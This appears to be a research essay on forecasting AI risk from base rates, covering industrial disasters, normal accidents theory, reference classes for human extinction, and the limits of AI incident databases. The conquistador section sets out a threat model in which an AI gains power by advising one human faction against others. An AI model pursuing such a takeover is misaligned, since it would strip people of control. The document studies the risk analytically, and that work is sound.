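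At Chernobyl, the operators probably set off the final explosion by trying to shut the reactor down. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly speed up the reaction as the rods entered the core. Engineers had discovered this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* adds that tests that year at the reactor that later exploded had also shown the effect. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

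Explanations of an accident can also change. In 1986 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators for breaking rules. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) withdrew several of those charges, because some of the supposed rules had not existed, and gave more weight to the reactor's design. A forecaster who classified Chernobyl as operator error in 1987 would have had to reclassify it in 1992. The operators' role is still disputed. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no departure from procedure, but the IAEA maintained that the operators had run the reactor with too few control rods in the core and changed the test plan on the spot.

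Kroll and colleagues blame Chernobyl partly on a rushed Soviet building program and compare this to the race between AI companies. But the IAEA's advisers assumed that Chernobyl's poor safety practices were typical of Soviet nuclear plants. If so, many other plants had the same practices and did not explode.

In December 1984 about 41 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* puts the deaths at more than 3,800, while *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 more over the next two decades. Competition had led the company to make its own hazardous ingredients on a site meant for light industry. It then cut staff, training and maintenance at the loss-making plant and let the refrigeration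 of the stored chemical lapse. A gas leak had already killed a worker there in 1981, and inspectors from the parent company had warned of serious hazards in 1982.

Bhopal resembles AI development mainly in the pressure to cut safety work when competition is fierce. It can also be compared with a plant in West Virginia where Union Carbide made the same pesticide. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes striking differences in design and operation between the two plants, but Jones notes in *Corporate Killing* that the West Virginia plant soon had a similar leak. Nobody died in that leak, which suggests that the differences may have affected the severity of accidents more than whether they happened, though two plants are too few to be sure.

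### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies with two properties will have serious accidents however well people manage them. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot follow at the time. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island.

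Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* points out that "normal" in normal accident theory means built into the system, not frequent. The theory therefore gives no accident rate. It is also hard to refute, because a complex system that has had no accident may simply not have had one yet.

According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow thought that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger involved serious management failures and were not inevitable, so he did not apply the theory to them. Citing these disasters to show that AI accidents are unavoidable contradicts his reading of them.

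*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes an argument by the researcher Matthijs Maas that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex, opaque and fast, and because its developers have competing aims and are racing one another. Possible remedies include limiting AI's autonomy and speed, and keeping it out of important functions. Other remedies involve a trade-off. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that centralizing a system makes it simpler but more tightly coupled, while decentralizing makes it more complex but more loosely coupled. For example, if a bank runs all its operations on one AI model, a single flaw can disrupt all of them. Splitting the work among twenty models can limit the effect of any one flaw but adds the risk of failures caused by interactions between models.

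### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A seal failed on that flight, destroying the shuttle and killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals, called O-rings, on earlier flights. Because those shuttles returned safely, people at NASA gradually accepted the damage. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

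The Challenger launch decision is also a well-known example of looking only at failures. On the evening before the launch, engineers warned that cold would weaken the O-ring seals. The discussion covered only the earlier flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear temperature pattern because damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. The presidential commission on the disaster later added the flights without damage. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

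Vaughan's account gives a reason to distrust risk estimates based on a clean record. Under formulas such as Laplace's rule, each success lowers the estimated failure rate. But if managers accept a little more risk after each success, the true rate rises while the estimate falls. An AI company that releases a model after seeing it break a rule harmlessly in testing may be less careful the next time.

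### High-reliability organizations

Other researchers have studied organizations that operate dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organizations investigate small irregularities, have people check one another's work and avoid blaming individuals for failures. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that teams of people and AI systems will have to work this way wherever errors could be catastrophic.

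The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is one of the best examples because its record can be compared with the Navy's earlier one. Leveson reports that the Navy lost a submarine about every three years until 1963, when it set up the program after the loss of the *Thresher*, and that no submarine in the program was lost in the next 54 years. Kroll and colleagues count one loss, the *Scorpion*, which sank after the Navy cut short its overhaul. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 18 submarines in that time. If losses were independent, the chance of losing one or none would be about 1 in 3.5 million, so the improvement is real whichever count is right. Submarine design and operations also changed, so the program may not account for all of the improvement.

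Studying successful organizations has the same flaw as studying failures. An aircraft carrier crew with a good safety record may check its equipment obsessively, but so may a crew that later has an accident. The two schools also disagree about safeguards. Perrow thought adding them makes a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. Leveson acknowledges this danger but thinks new controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep that model up to date.

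These accounts lead to different predictions about AI companies.

| Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Careful companies will also have serious accidents once fast, opaque systems run important functions | Very heavy use of such systems without a serious accident |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff will come to accept anomalies that do no visible harm | Companies still delay releases over harmless anomalies after years of success |
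| High reliability | Companies with strong safety practices will have far fewer accidents than others running similar systems | Similar accident rates at both kinds of company |

Forecasters need separate base rates for well-run and badly run companies if the high-reliability researchers are right, but if Perrow is right, the type of system matters more than who runs it.

### The six lessons in *Unsafe at any AUC*

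Kroll and colleagues group the causes of past disasters into six "unlearned lessons".

| Lesson | Disasters cited include | Claimed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Treating benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Rewarding releases and growth over safety |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, USS *Scorpion* | Racing to bring out new models |
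| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and guard models |
| Passing responsibility down | Air France 447, Chernobyl | Blaming the human who was meant to check the AI |

Silicon Valley Bank illustrates how an organization can suppress bad news. Its risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed it.

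The paper draws its cases from "several salient examples" of failure and does not claim to be exhaustive. This is a reasonable way to identify mistakes that can contribute to a disaster, but it cannot show how common those mistakes are among organizations that avoid disaster, or how much each one raises the risk. Chernobyl supports three of the six lessons, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence.

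Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions for disaster exist widely in the information technology sector, which is a reason to doubt that the mistakes predict disasters well. If most technology companies rush their work and discourage bad news, but few have disasters, then finding these habits at an AI company is only weak evidence that it will have one. A plausible reply is that most software could not kill anyone, so the same habits become more dangerous as AI takes over riskier work. Testing this would require companies doing equally risky work with and without those habits.

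### From warning signs to forecasts

Investigations are most useful for making checklists. Someone assessing an AI company could ask whether any safeguard works independently of the model, who can stop a release, and what happened the last time an employee reported a problem. A question takes little effort to ask, so it is worth including on much weaker evidence than a forecast needs. But Kroll and colleagues warn that a checklist becomes an empty ritual if nothing happens when a company fails it.

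The same cases can support conditional claims, for example that a company is at greater risk if it has removed independent safeguards. Estimating how much greater the risk is requires a comparison group. Suppose researchers found that companies that overrule their safety staff have three times as many serious accidents as similar companies that don't. A forecaster with a base rate of 2 percent a year for companies that don't overrule their safety staff could then use 6 percent for those that do. The 2 percent would still have to come from a record that includes years without accidents.

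Outside audits could eventually supply such a record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how AI companies make safety decisions as well as how their models behave. If auditors asked every company the same questions, they would collect answers even from companies that never have an accident, and would do so before anyone knew which companies would have one. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so it could take many years of audits to tell which answers predict accidents.

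## Species, conquest and past inventions as classes for AI takeover and extinction

Accident records and investigations contain no human extinctions or AI takeovers. Freitas-Groff's study is the most systematic attempt to find base rates for them elsewhere. It won a second prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for work that might change the funder's views on AI risk.

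Freitas-Groff treats the arrival of superhuman AGI as a new member of six reference classes. Five of them give estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

| Class | What stands in for human extinction | Range | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Other species dying out after a more capable one arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions | Extinction caused by an invention that looked threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
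| Product defects | Recalls, withdrawals and deaths of users | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Recorded deaths, extrapolated to eight billion | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, engineered pandemics and others | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The sixth class, governments and corporations, appears only in the estimates of how much AI might control. Freitas-Groff considered counting the deaths of minority languages as extinctions caused by states, but decided this mostly measured assimilation.

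Freitas-Groff starts with equal weights, then reduces them for estimates that largely repeat one another and raises them for classes that seem especially relevant. Species get the most weight, known extinction threats come next, and the others get far less. Estimates from the two favored classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000, which helps explain why the final estimates of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

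Some of the classes are very loose fits. Manufacturers recall 58.5 percent of American car models within 50 years, but the chance that a defect kills a given owner is about 4 in 100 million. Neither figure says much about extinction unless any serious defect in a superhuman AI would kill everyone, which some people do believe. For AI systems to date, Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the death tolls of a few dozen fatal incidents at most, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. (The top of that range also seems to be a ten-year figure entered by mistake. The study's annual estimate implies about 0.5 percent over 50 years.)

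Known extinction threats are a more serious comparison. The case that AGI could kill everyone rests mostly on argument, as did the case for other threats before anyone estimated their probability. The estimated probabilities are tiny, partly because it is hard to kill everyone by accident. Freitas-Groff therefore expects them to be too low for AGI, which might try to kill everyone.

### Counting clever species

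After humans spread around the world, 67 percent of the genera of very large animals, or megafauna, died out. (A genus is a group of closely related species.) If AGI did to us what we did to them, and humanity were a typical victim, our chance of extinction would be 67 percent.

But other clever animals have evolved too, and Freitas-Groff found no other species that had caused widespread extinctions. The average effect of a clever newcomer is therefore the human figure divided by the number of clever newcomers. Dividing by the four living genera of great apes gives 17 percent, and dividing by the 72 genera of primates gives 0.9 percent. Counting species instead of genera, or including smaller victims, also changes the answer.

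| Losses after humans arrived | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% (÷ 4) | 0.9% (÷ 72) |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% (÷ 8) | 0.1% (÷ 450) |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% (÷ 8) | 0.08% (÷ 450) |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% (÷ 8) | 0.04% (÷ 450) |

The highest figure in the table is about 1,900 times the lowest, so the class badly fails the test that small changes to its boundary should not change the figure much. The other tests for a reference class help to narrow the choice.

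A reference class of humans alone leaves out every clever species that did no such damage, so the estimate needs a denominator that includes them. Taxonomic groups are better than a list that a forecaster made up to suit an argument, because zoologists defined them for other purposes. But a forecaster can still choose between apes and primates, or between counting genera and counting species, after seeing the result of each choice.

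The measure of exposure is also doubtful, both in species and in years. The number of living species is a poor count of how many clever species have ever appeared, and Freitas-Groff left out extinct ones to avoid counting species that were very short-lived. Adding extinct great apes would lower the 17 percent. The megafauna also died out over about 36,000 years, and it is unclear how to convert that period to AI's first 50 years. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two assumptions: that AI would move at the pace of a biological species, so almost none of the damage would occur in those 50 years, and that the pace depends on the number of computations, so all of it would.

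The choice of divisor depends mostly on what gave humans their power over other animals. If being cleverer than their neighbors was enough, all primates arguably belong in the class. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and yet never controlled the fate of mice. If the power came from something only humans have, such as the ability to build on the knowledge of earlier generations, the class has one member and is effectively an analogy.

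The great apes are easier to defend as a reference class than the primates. Freitas-Groff chose 450 as a rough count of animals with brains at least as large for their bodies as a gorilla's or a whale's, but most of the primates on the list are monkeys, lemurs and their relatives, and few people who worry about AGI imagine a system comparable to a lemur. Still, the great apes include only four genera, one of them destructive, so the 95 percent interval for the share of such genera that would cause mass extinctions is wide, from 0.6 to 81 percent.

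Comparing cases within the class requires no divisor. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent of megafauna died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where humans or their ancestors had lived for far longer, 11 to 26 percent did. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI might become superhuman too quickly for people to adapt. The continents differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than the overall rate because it looks at similar animals facing the same newcomer.

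### Earlier human species

Our extinct relatives are perhaps a closer match for humanity's position than mammoths are. The blogger Scott Alexander uses them in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* to answer people who say that no invention has ever killed everyone. He counts about a dozen times when a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent successor, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent.

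Alexander offers this figure to show how easy it is to find a rival base rate, not as a forecast. The rate is much lower under a stricter definition of extinction. By one count, *Homo sapiens* may have driven only one of about 18 species in the human genus to extinction, the Neanderthals, or about 6 percent. Changes in climate probably killed off most of the others, and some populations interbred with ours. Whether the rate is 6 or 100 percent depends largely on whether a species counts as "wiped out" when it evolves into its successor or merges with it.

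### Inventions that looked dangerous

For the inventions class, Freitas-Groff searched Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for those that could have inspired a plausible story about human extinction. None caused extinction, so the estimate comes from the Jeffreys formula for zero events, 0.5/(*n* + 1). The result depends on how the inventions are counted.

| Method of counting | Inventions (*n*) | Estimated chance of extinction | 99% upper bound |
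|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| The share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening, applied to the past | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

At the upper bound, there would be only a 1 percent chance of getting through all the inventions without an extinction.

With no extinctions to count, anyone can lower the estimate by dividing inventions more finely. Counting gunpowder, cannons and muskets as three inventions instead of one adds two cases without extinction to the record, but no new evidence about AI. Including inventions that could never have killed everyone also lowers the estimate. If the list contained only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the formula would give about 17 percent.

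The choice of prior affects the estimate even more than the number of inventions counted. The Jeffreys prior starts with a 50 percent chance that the first threatening invention kills everyone. A prior equivalent to having seen one extinction in 1,000 inventions would give about 0.1 percent whether the list had 7 entries or 81. Freitas-Groff treats the result from this class as something like an upper limit, because the calculation ignores everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

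### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would gain between 5 and 60 percent of the resources humans now control, with averages of 16 to 26 percent depending on the method. These figures are far higher than the estimates for extinction.

The figures come from very different kinds of evidence:

- Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated animals make up only 0.016 percent of its living matter.
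- The US government, including states and cities, spends an amount equal to 44 percent of national output, and corporations hold 54 percent of the world's assets.
- Potentially transformative inventions had about an 18 percent chance of transforming the world within 50 years.
- Extrapolating current trends, AI could automate 34 to 69 percent of economic activity within 50 years of becoming superhuman.

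Some of these figures are shares and others are probabilities. A certainty that AI will control a fifth of the economy and a one-in-five chance that it will control everything would both count as 20 percent, although the second is much more alarming. Governments and corporations also do not hold their resources against humanity as a hostile AI might, since people vote for governments and own stock in companies.

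The study's author explained to a reader that the range of 5 to 60 percent is the share of civilization's future value that will depend on what AI systems do. It is not the probability of a takeover, because humans might still be telling those systems what to do.

Freitas-Groff was surprised that control came out so much more likely than extinction. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because an AI that had killed everyone would presumably control whatever was left. But the gap also reflects history, since states and companies have gained enormous power, and inventions have transformed the world many times, without causing human extinction.

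### Two ways to average

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in two ways. The weighted arithmetic mean gives a 3.75 percent chance of extinction within 50 years. The weighted geometric mean of the odds gives 0.03 percent, which is more than 100 times lower.

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. For the geometric mean, one first converts each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), then multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root:

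*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The combined probability is *o*/(1 + *o*). Weights make some classes count more than others in either method.

The arithmetic mean of just two classes, inventions at 3.9 percent and known extinction threats at 0.005 percent, is about 2 percent. Their odds are roughly 1 to 24 and 1 to 18,600, and the geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 670, or 0.15 percent. As the lower estimate falls toward zero, the geometric mean keeps falling too, but the arithmetic mean stays close to half the higher estimate.

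*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If one of several models is right and nobody knows which, the laws of probability imply that the chance of the event is the average of the models' probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds can also give probabilities that don't sum to 100 percent. If exactly one of three candidates must win, and three experts each give a different candidate 50 percent and the other two 25 percent, it gives every candidate 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5. Scaling the results up to 100 fixes the total, but then a candidate's chance depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

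There is also a practical argument for the arithmetic mean. If one surveyor gives a building a 10 percent chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a billion, it would be wise to sleep elsewhere. The arithmetic mean, 5 percent, supports that decision, but the geometric mean of the odds, about 1 in 95,000, does not.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that a very low estimate may reflect strong evidence. If one forecaster says 10 percent, it should matter whether a well-informed colleague says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5 percent in both cases, while the geometric mean falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. If everyone agrees on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, the geometric mean also gives the same answer whether they update before or after averaging. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, it did slightly better than the arithmetic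 mean, with an average error score of 0.116 compared with 0.122.

That record comes from combining the estimates of different people, who may each know something the others don't. Reference classes are more like rival models. An astronomer's very low estimate for asteroids reflects excellent knowledge of asteroids, but it is not strong evidence that AI is safe, and using the geometric mean treats it as if it were. The arithmetic mean is therefore easier to defend here, but it is not a perfect fit, because AGI could belong to several classes at once and there may be no single right one.

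Either average can obscure how much a single estimate affects the result. Giving the 67 percent figure for megafauna a weight of 5 percent would add 3.4 percentage points to an arithmetic mean, almost as much as Freitas-Groff's whole estimate. A single estimate of zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure, which is reasonable but arbitrary. Readers learn more from seeing the classes and weights separately than from either average.

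### Small forces that conquered large societies

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* uses conquest, a class that Freitas-Groff left out. In the early 16th century, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, each starting with at most a few hundred soldiers. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

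Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquistadors had better weapons than the Aztecs and Incas, but not overwhelmingly better ones, and Kokotajlo thinks the rest of their advantage came from experience and diplomacy. The conquistadors exploited local divisions, and local allies eventually made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army. An AI might similarly gain power by advising one human faction in its conflicts with others.

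Critics objected that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a society that has lost 90 percent of its strength can vastly outnumber a few hundred invaders. The main question is whether a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. One critic argued that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people can hardly act as a society at all, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests and kept his view.

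The more damaging objection to using these conquests for a base rate is that Kokotajlo started with successes. The reply is that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were few comparable failures to leave out. Kokotajlo also predicted that a third such conquest must have happened around the same time, then looked for one and found Afonso. That was a fair test of whether such conquests clustered in one period, but a search for successful conquerors will not find the expeditions that failed.

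These cases are good evidence against the claim that a small force can never take over a much larger society. Estimating how often such takeovers succeed would require a list of all the small forces that tried. The list would also have to include societies that held out against stronger newcomers, such as Japan, which faced far better-armed Western powers in the 1850s and kept its independence by modernizing.

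### Failed predictions of doom

Skeptics prefer the class of past predictions that a new technology would end the world. There have been many, and none came true, so the base rate is zero. *On AI Doom* accepts that this would be a good reason to discount today's fears if every generation had made an equally well-reasoned case for its own apocalypse, but questions whether earlier generations really feared extinction.

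A fair version of this class would need a rule for which predictions to include. A preacher's prediction of the Last Judgment has little in common with a physicist's worry about nuclear war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a better example. In 1951 he wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would by the end of the century have died out, fallen back into barbarism or united under a single government, but none of these happened.

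The strongest objection to judging predictions of human extinction by their track record is that such a prediction can come true only once, as *Memetic Judo #1* points out. Nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past predictions would consist entirely of failures, even if each had had a 30 percent chance of coming true.

But many people who predicted doom also predicted lesser disasters, which people would have survived to record. If civilization had collapsed, or a world government had formed, people would remember Russell as right. A list of well-argued warnings about disasters of that size could show how often such warnings come true. It would help us judge how far to trust people who raise alarms, but it would be only indirect evidence about AI.

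### Why nobody records an extinction

Every attempt to learn about human extinction from human history has the same problem. Anyone who calculates the base rate of human extinction will get zero, because only surviving humans can calculate it. This applies to the critics' point, which *red teaming existential risk from ai* repeats, that the base rate is zero.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the problem with a simple model, in which a catastrophe happens with probability *P* and humans survive it with probability *Q*. If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, then out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would happen on 500, and people would survive it on only 50 of those. People would then be alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9 percent, would have a catastrophe in their history. People who judged the risk from the histories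 of these 550 planets would greatly underestimate it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that frequencies in the historical record systematically understate the risk of any catastrophe that would leave no observers. The error is larger for deadlier catastrophes.

Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the effect biases estimates in this way, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against adjusting for it. The disagreement depends largely on whether people should treat their own survival as evidence.

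Suppose we know that our planet has had no catastrophe and want to know whether *P* is 50 percent or 5 percent. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 have people and no past catastrophe if *P* is 50 percent, and 950 do if it is 5 percent. Our situation is therefore nearly twice as likely if *P* is 5 percent. Someone who takes survival for granted would count only the planets that still have people. Of those, 91 percent have had no catastrophe if *P* is 50 percent, and 99.5 percent if it is 5 percent, so the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the lower value.

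Treating survival as evidence seems more sensible. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed dying, but still has good reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose.

Even then, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety the shorter it is. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses humanity's long survival to put an upper bound on the risk from natural causes, and excludes man-made ones. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the natural risk is probably below about 1 in 67,000 a year. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, so by the same rule the extinction risk from them is probably below about 4 percent a year.

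For recent technologies, the short record is a bigger problem than survivorship bias. Freitas-Groff likewise thinks most man-made risks are too new for this bias to have distorted the estimates much. The species class mostly avoids the bias because humans were still around to count the animals that died out.

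## AI incident databases and public reports

Several groups collect reports of AI incidents, and their lists run to thousands of entries. Like investigations of single disasters, these lists can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how often it happens, because they contain only incidents that journalists, users and editors noticed.

### How an event becomes an entry

The best-known list is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder writes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) that it began in 2018 as a "humble spreadsheet". An entry usually starts when someone submits a news article about a harm. A human editor then decides whether the article describes an incident, defined in the database as an alleged event that involved an AI system and harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. If it does, the editor creates a numbered entry or adds the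 article to an existing one for the same event. Because an allegation is enough, a lawsuit against a chatbot's developer can become an entry before any court has ruled on it. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports on about 1,460 incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated list called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a news service supplies groups of articles about the same event. A language model then labels each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. The software processes four days of news at a time, so an accident and a lawsuit about it months later may become two entries.

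Neither the OECD monitor nor the AIID has one entry per harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AIID can instead combine many harms in one entry, such as the one covering more than 8,000 people whom the messaging service Discord wrongly banned over harmless images.

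### What the counts show

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual count was below 100 before 2022. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. These totals can change because editors keep adding older events, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

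The AIID added 148 entries from May to July 2026, according to its quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Atherton reported 101 new entries in the autumn 2025 roundup, 108 in the winter one and 109 in the spring one.

| Kind of incident | New entries, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
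| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Policing, surveillance and public services | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and rents | 5 |

Atherton, who edits the database, warns that the group sizes do not measure how often each harm occurred. Scams are therefore not necessarily two or three times as common as failures of AI agents. The group sizes partly reflect what Atherton was researching at the time. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backward. Judging by their titles, about 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and 14 of those are among the 25 political cases. Without that search, political influence would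 have tied for sixth place in the table instead of coming second.

The rise from 109 entries to 148 doesn't show that more incidents happened in those three months either. Going by the dates in the list, only 56 of the 148 events took place between May and July 2026. Another 35 happened earlier in the year, 53 happened in 2025 or before, and four have no date.

Each entry also counts once, however serious it was, so the total is a poor measure of severity. The same batch includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved, and a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona.

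### Which events go missing

An event must pass six filters to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database's maintainers must then find the report and judge that it fits their definition of an incident. If half the events that reached each filter passed it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database.

The filters favor events such as a fatal robotaxi crash in the United States, which is very likely to be included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone describes the harm.

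The AIID's coverage leans toward English-language media and high-profile events. Atherton, one of its editors, searched Balkan news sources in the spring of 2026 to reduce this gap. Such searches make trends harder to study, because the count for a region jumps when an editor starts looking there.

The database also depends on few people. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit what they happen to read. If one prolific contributor lost interest in robotaxis, the number of robotaxi incidents reported could fall even if the cars had just as many accidents.

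Reporting delays distort incident counts for the most recent months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars. Some very late reports pull that average up, and the paper's fitted curve implies that half arrive within about 17 days. For deepfakes since 2021, half arrive within a day. Counts for recent months will therefore overstate deepfakes relative to self-driving car incidents until the slower reports come in.

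News coverage of incidents can also lead to more reports of them. In February 2026 an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported, under a headline that referred to a "study", that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Stories like that probably encourage more people to look for deepfake fraud and report it, which would add to the database's count. However, attention to AI in general has grown even faster than attention to its failures, as incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news (OECD, 2025).

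### A check against compulsory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare the AIID with a more complete record. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions.

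The gap in the totals matters more because the two series hardly rose and fell together. Their correlation was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20. The team also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of labels agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

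This comparison is imperfect, because the state's figures include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, and the AIID includes some crashes outside California. Counts of fatal crashes might match better. But a forecaster would have learned almost nothing from the AIID about whether self-driving cars were having more collisions.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, but the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The decline was too small to rule out chance, and looking for it required mileage data.

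Reading the entries was more useful than counting them. Abraham and colleagues used the reports alone to identify Waymo's first recorded collision in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious accident in 2023. They regard this as evidence that experts can judge a risk from incident reports even when the counts are misleading. This is encouraging, but the team already knew how the industry had developed and might have done worse with an unfamiliar technology.

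### Automated severity labels

MIT's incident tracker adds labels to the AIID's entries. A language model rates the severity of each kind of harm and classifies each incident by type of risk and by whether anyone caused the harm on purpose. About half of the incidents are labeled "intentional". A forecaster interested in accidents can use these labels to exclude scams and deepfakes, which helps avoid mixing accidents and misuse in one reference class.

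MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the figures. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model interprets the reports as an expert would, and would not correct for incidents that were never reported.

News-based incident databases are likely to far overstate how often AI failures are severe, because the press covers a larger share of severe harms than of minor ones. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 minor harms and 10 deaths, and the press covers every death but only 1 percent of the minor harms. The database would then contain 10 minor harms and 10 deaths, so half of its entries would be fatal, although only about 1 percent of the harms were.

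### A forecast of recorded incidents

In January 2026 a team at a forecasting hackathon predicted that the AIID's annual count of incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. They used a Poisson regression, in which the expected number grows by a constant factor each year. They let the growth rate change around 2021, when the count began to climb steeply, and gave recent years more weight. A separate model predicted how the total would divide among types of risk. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to get a range.

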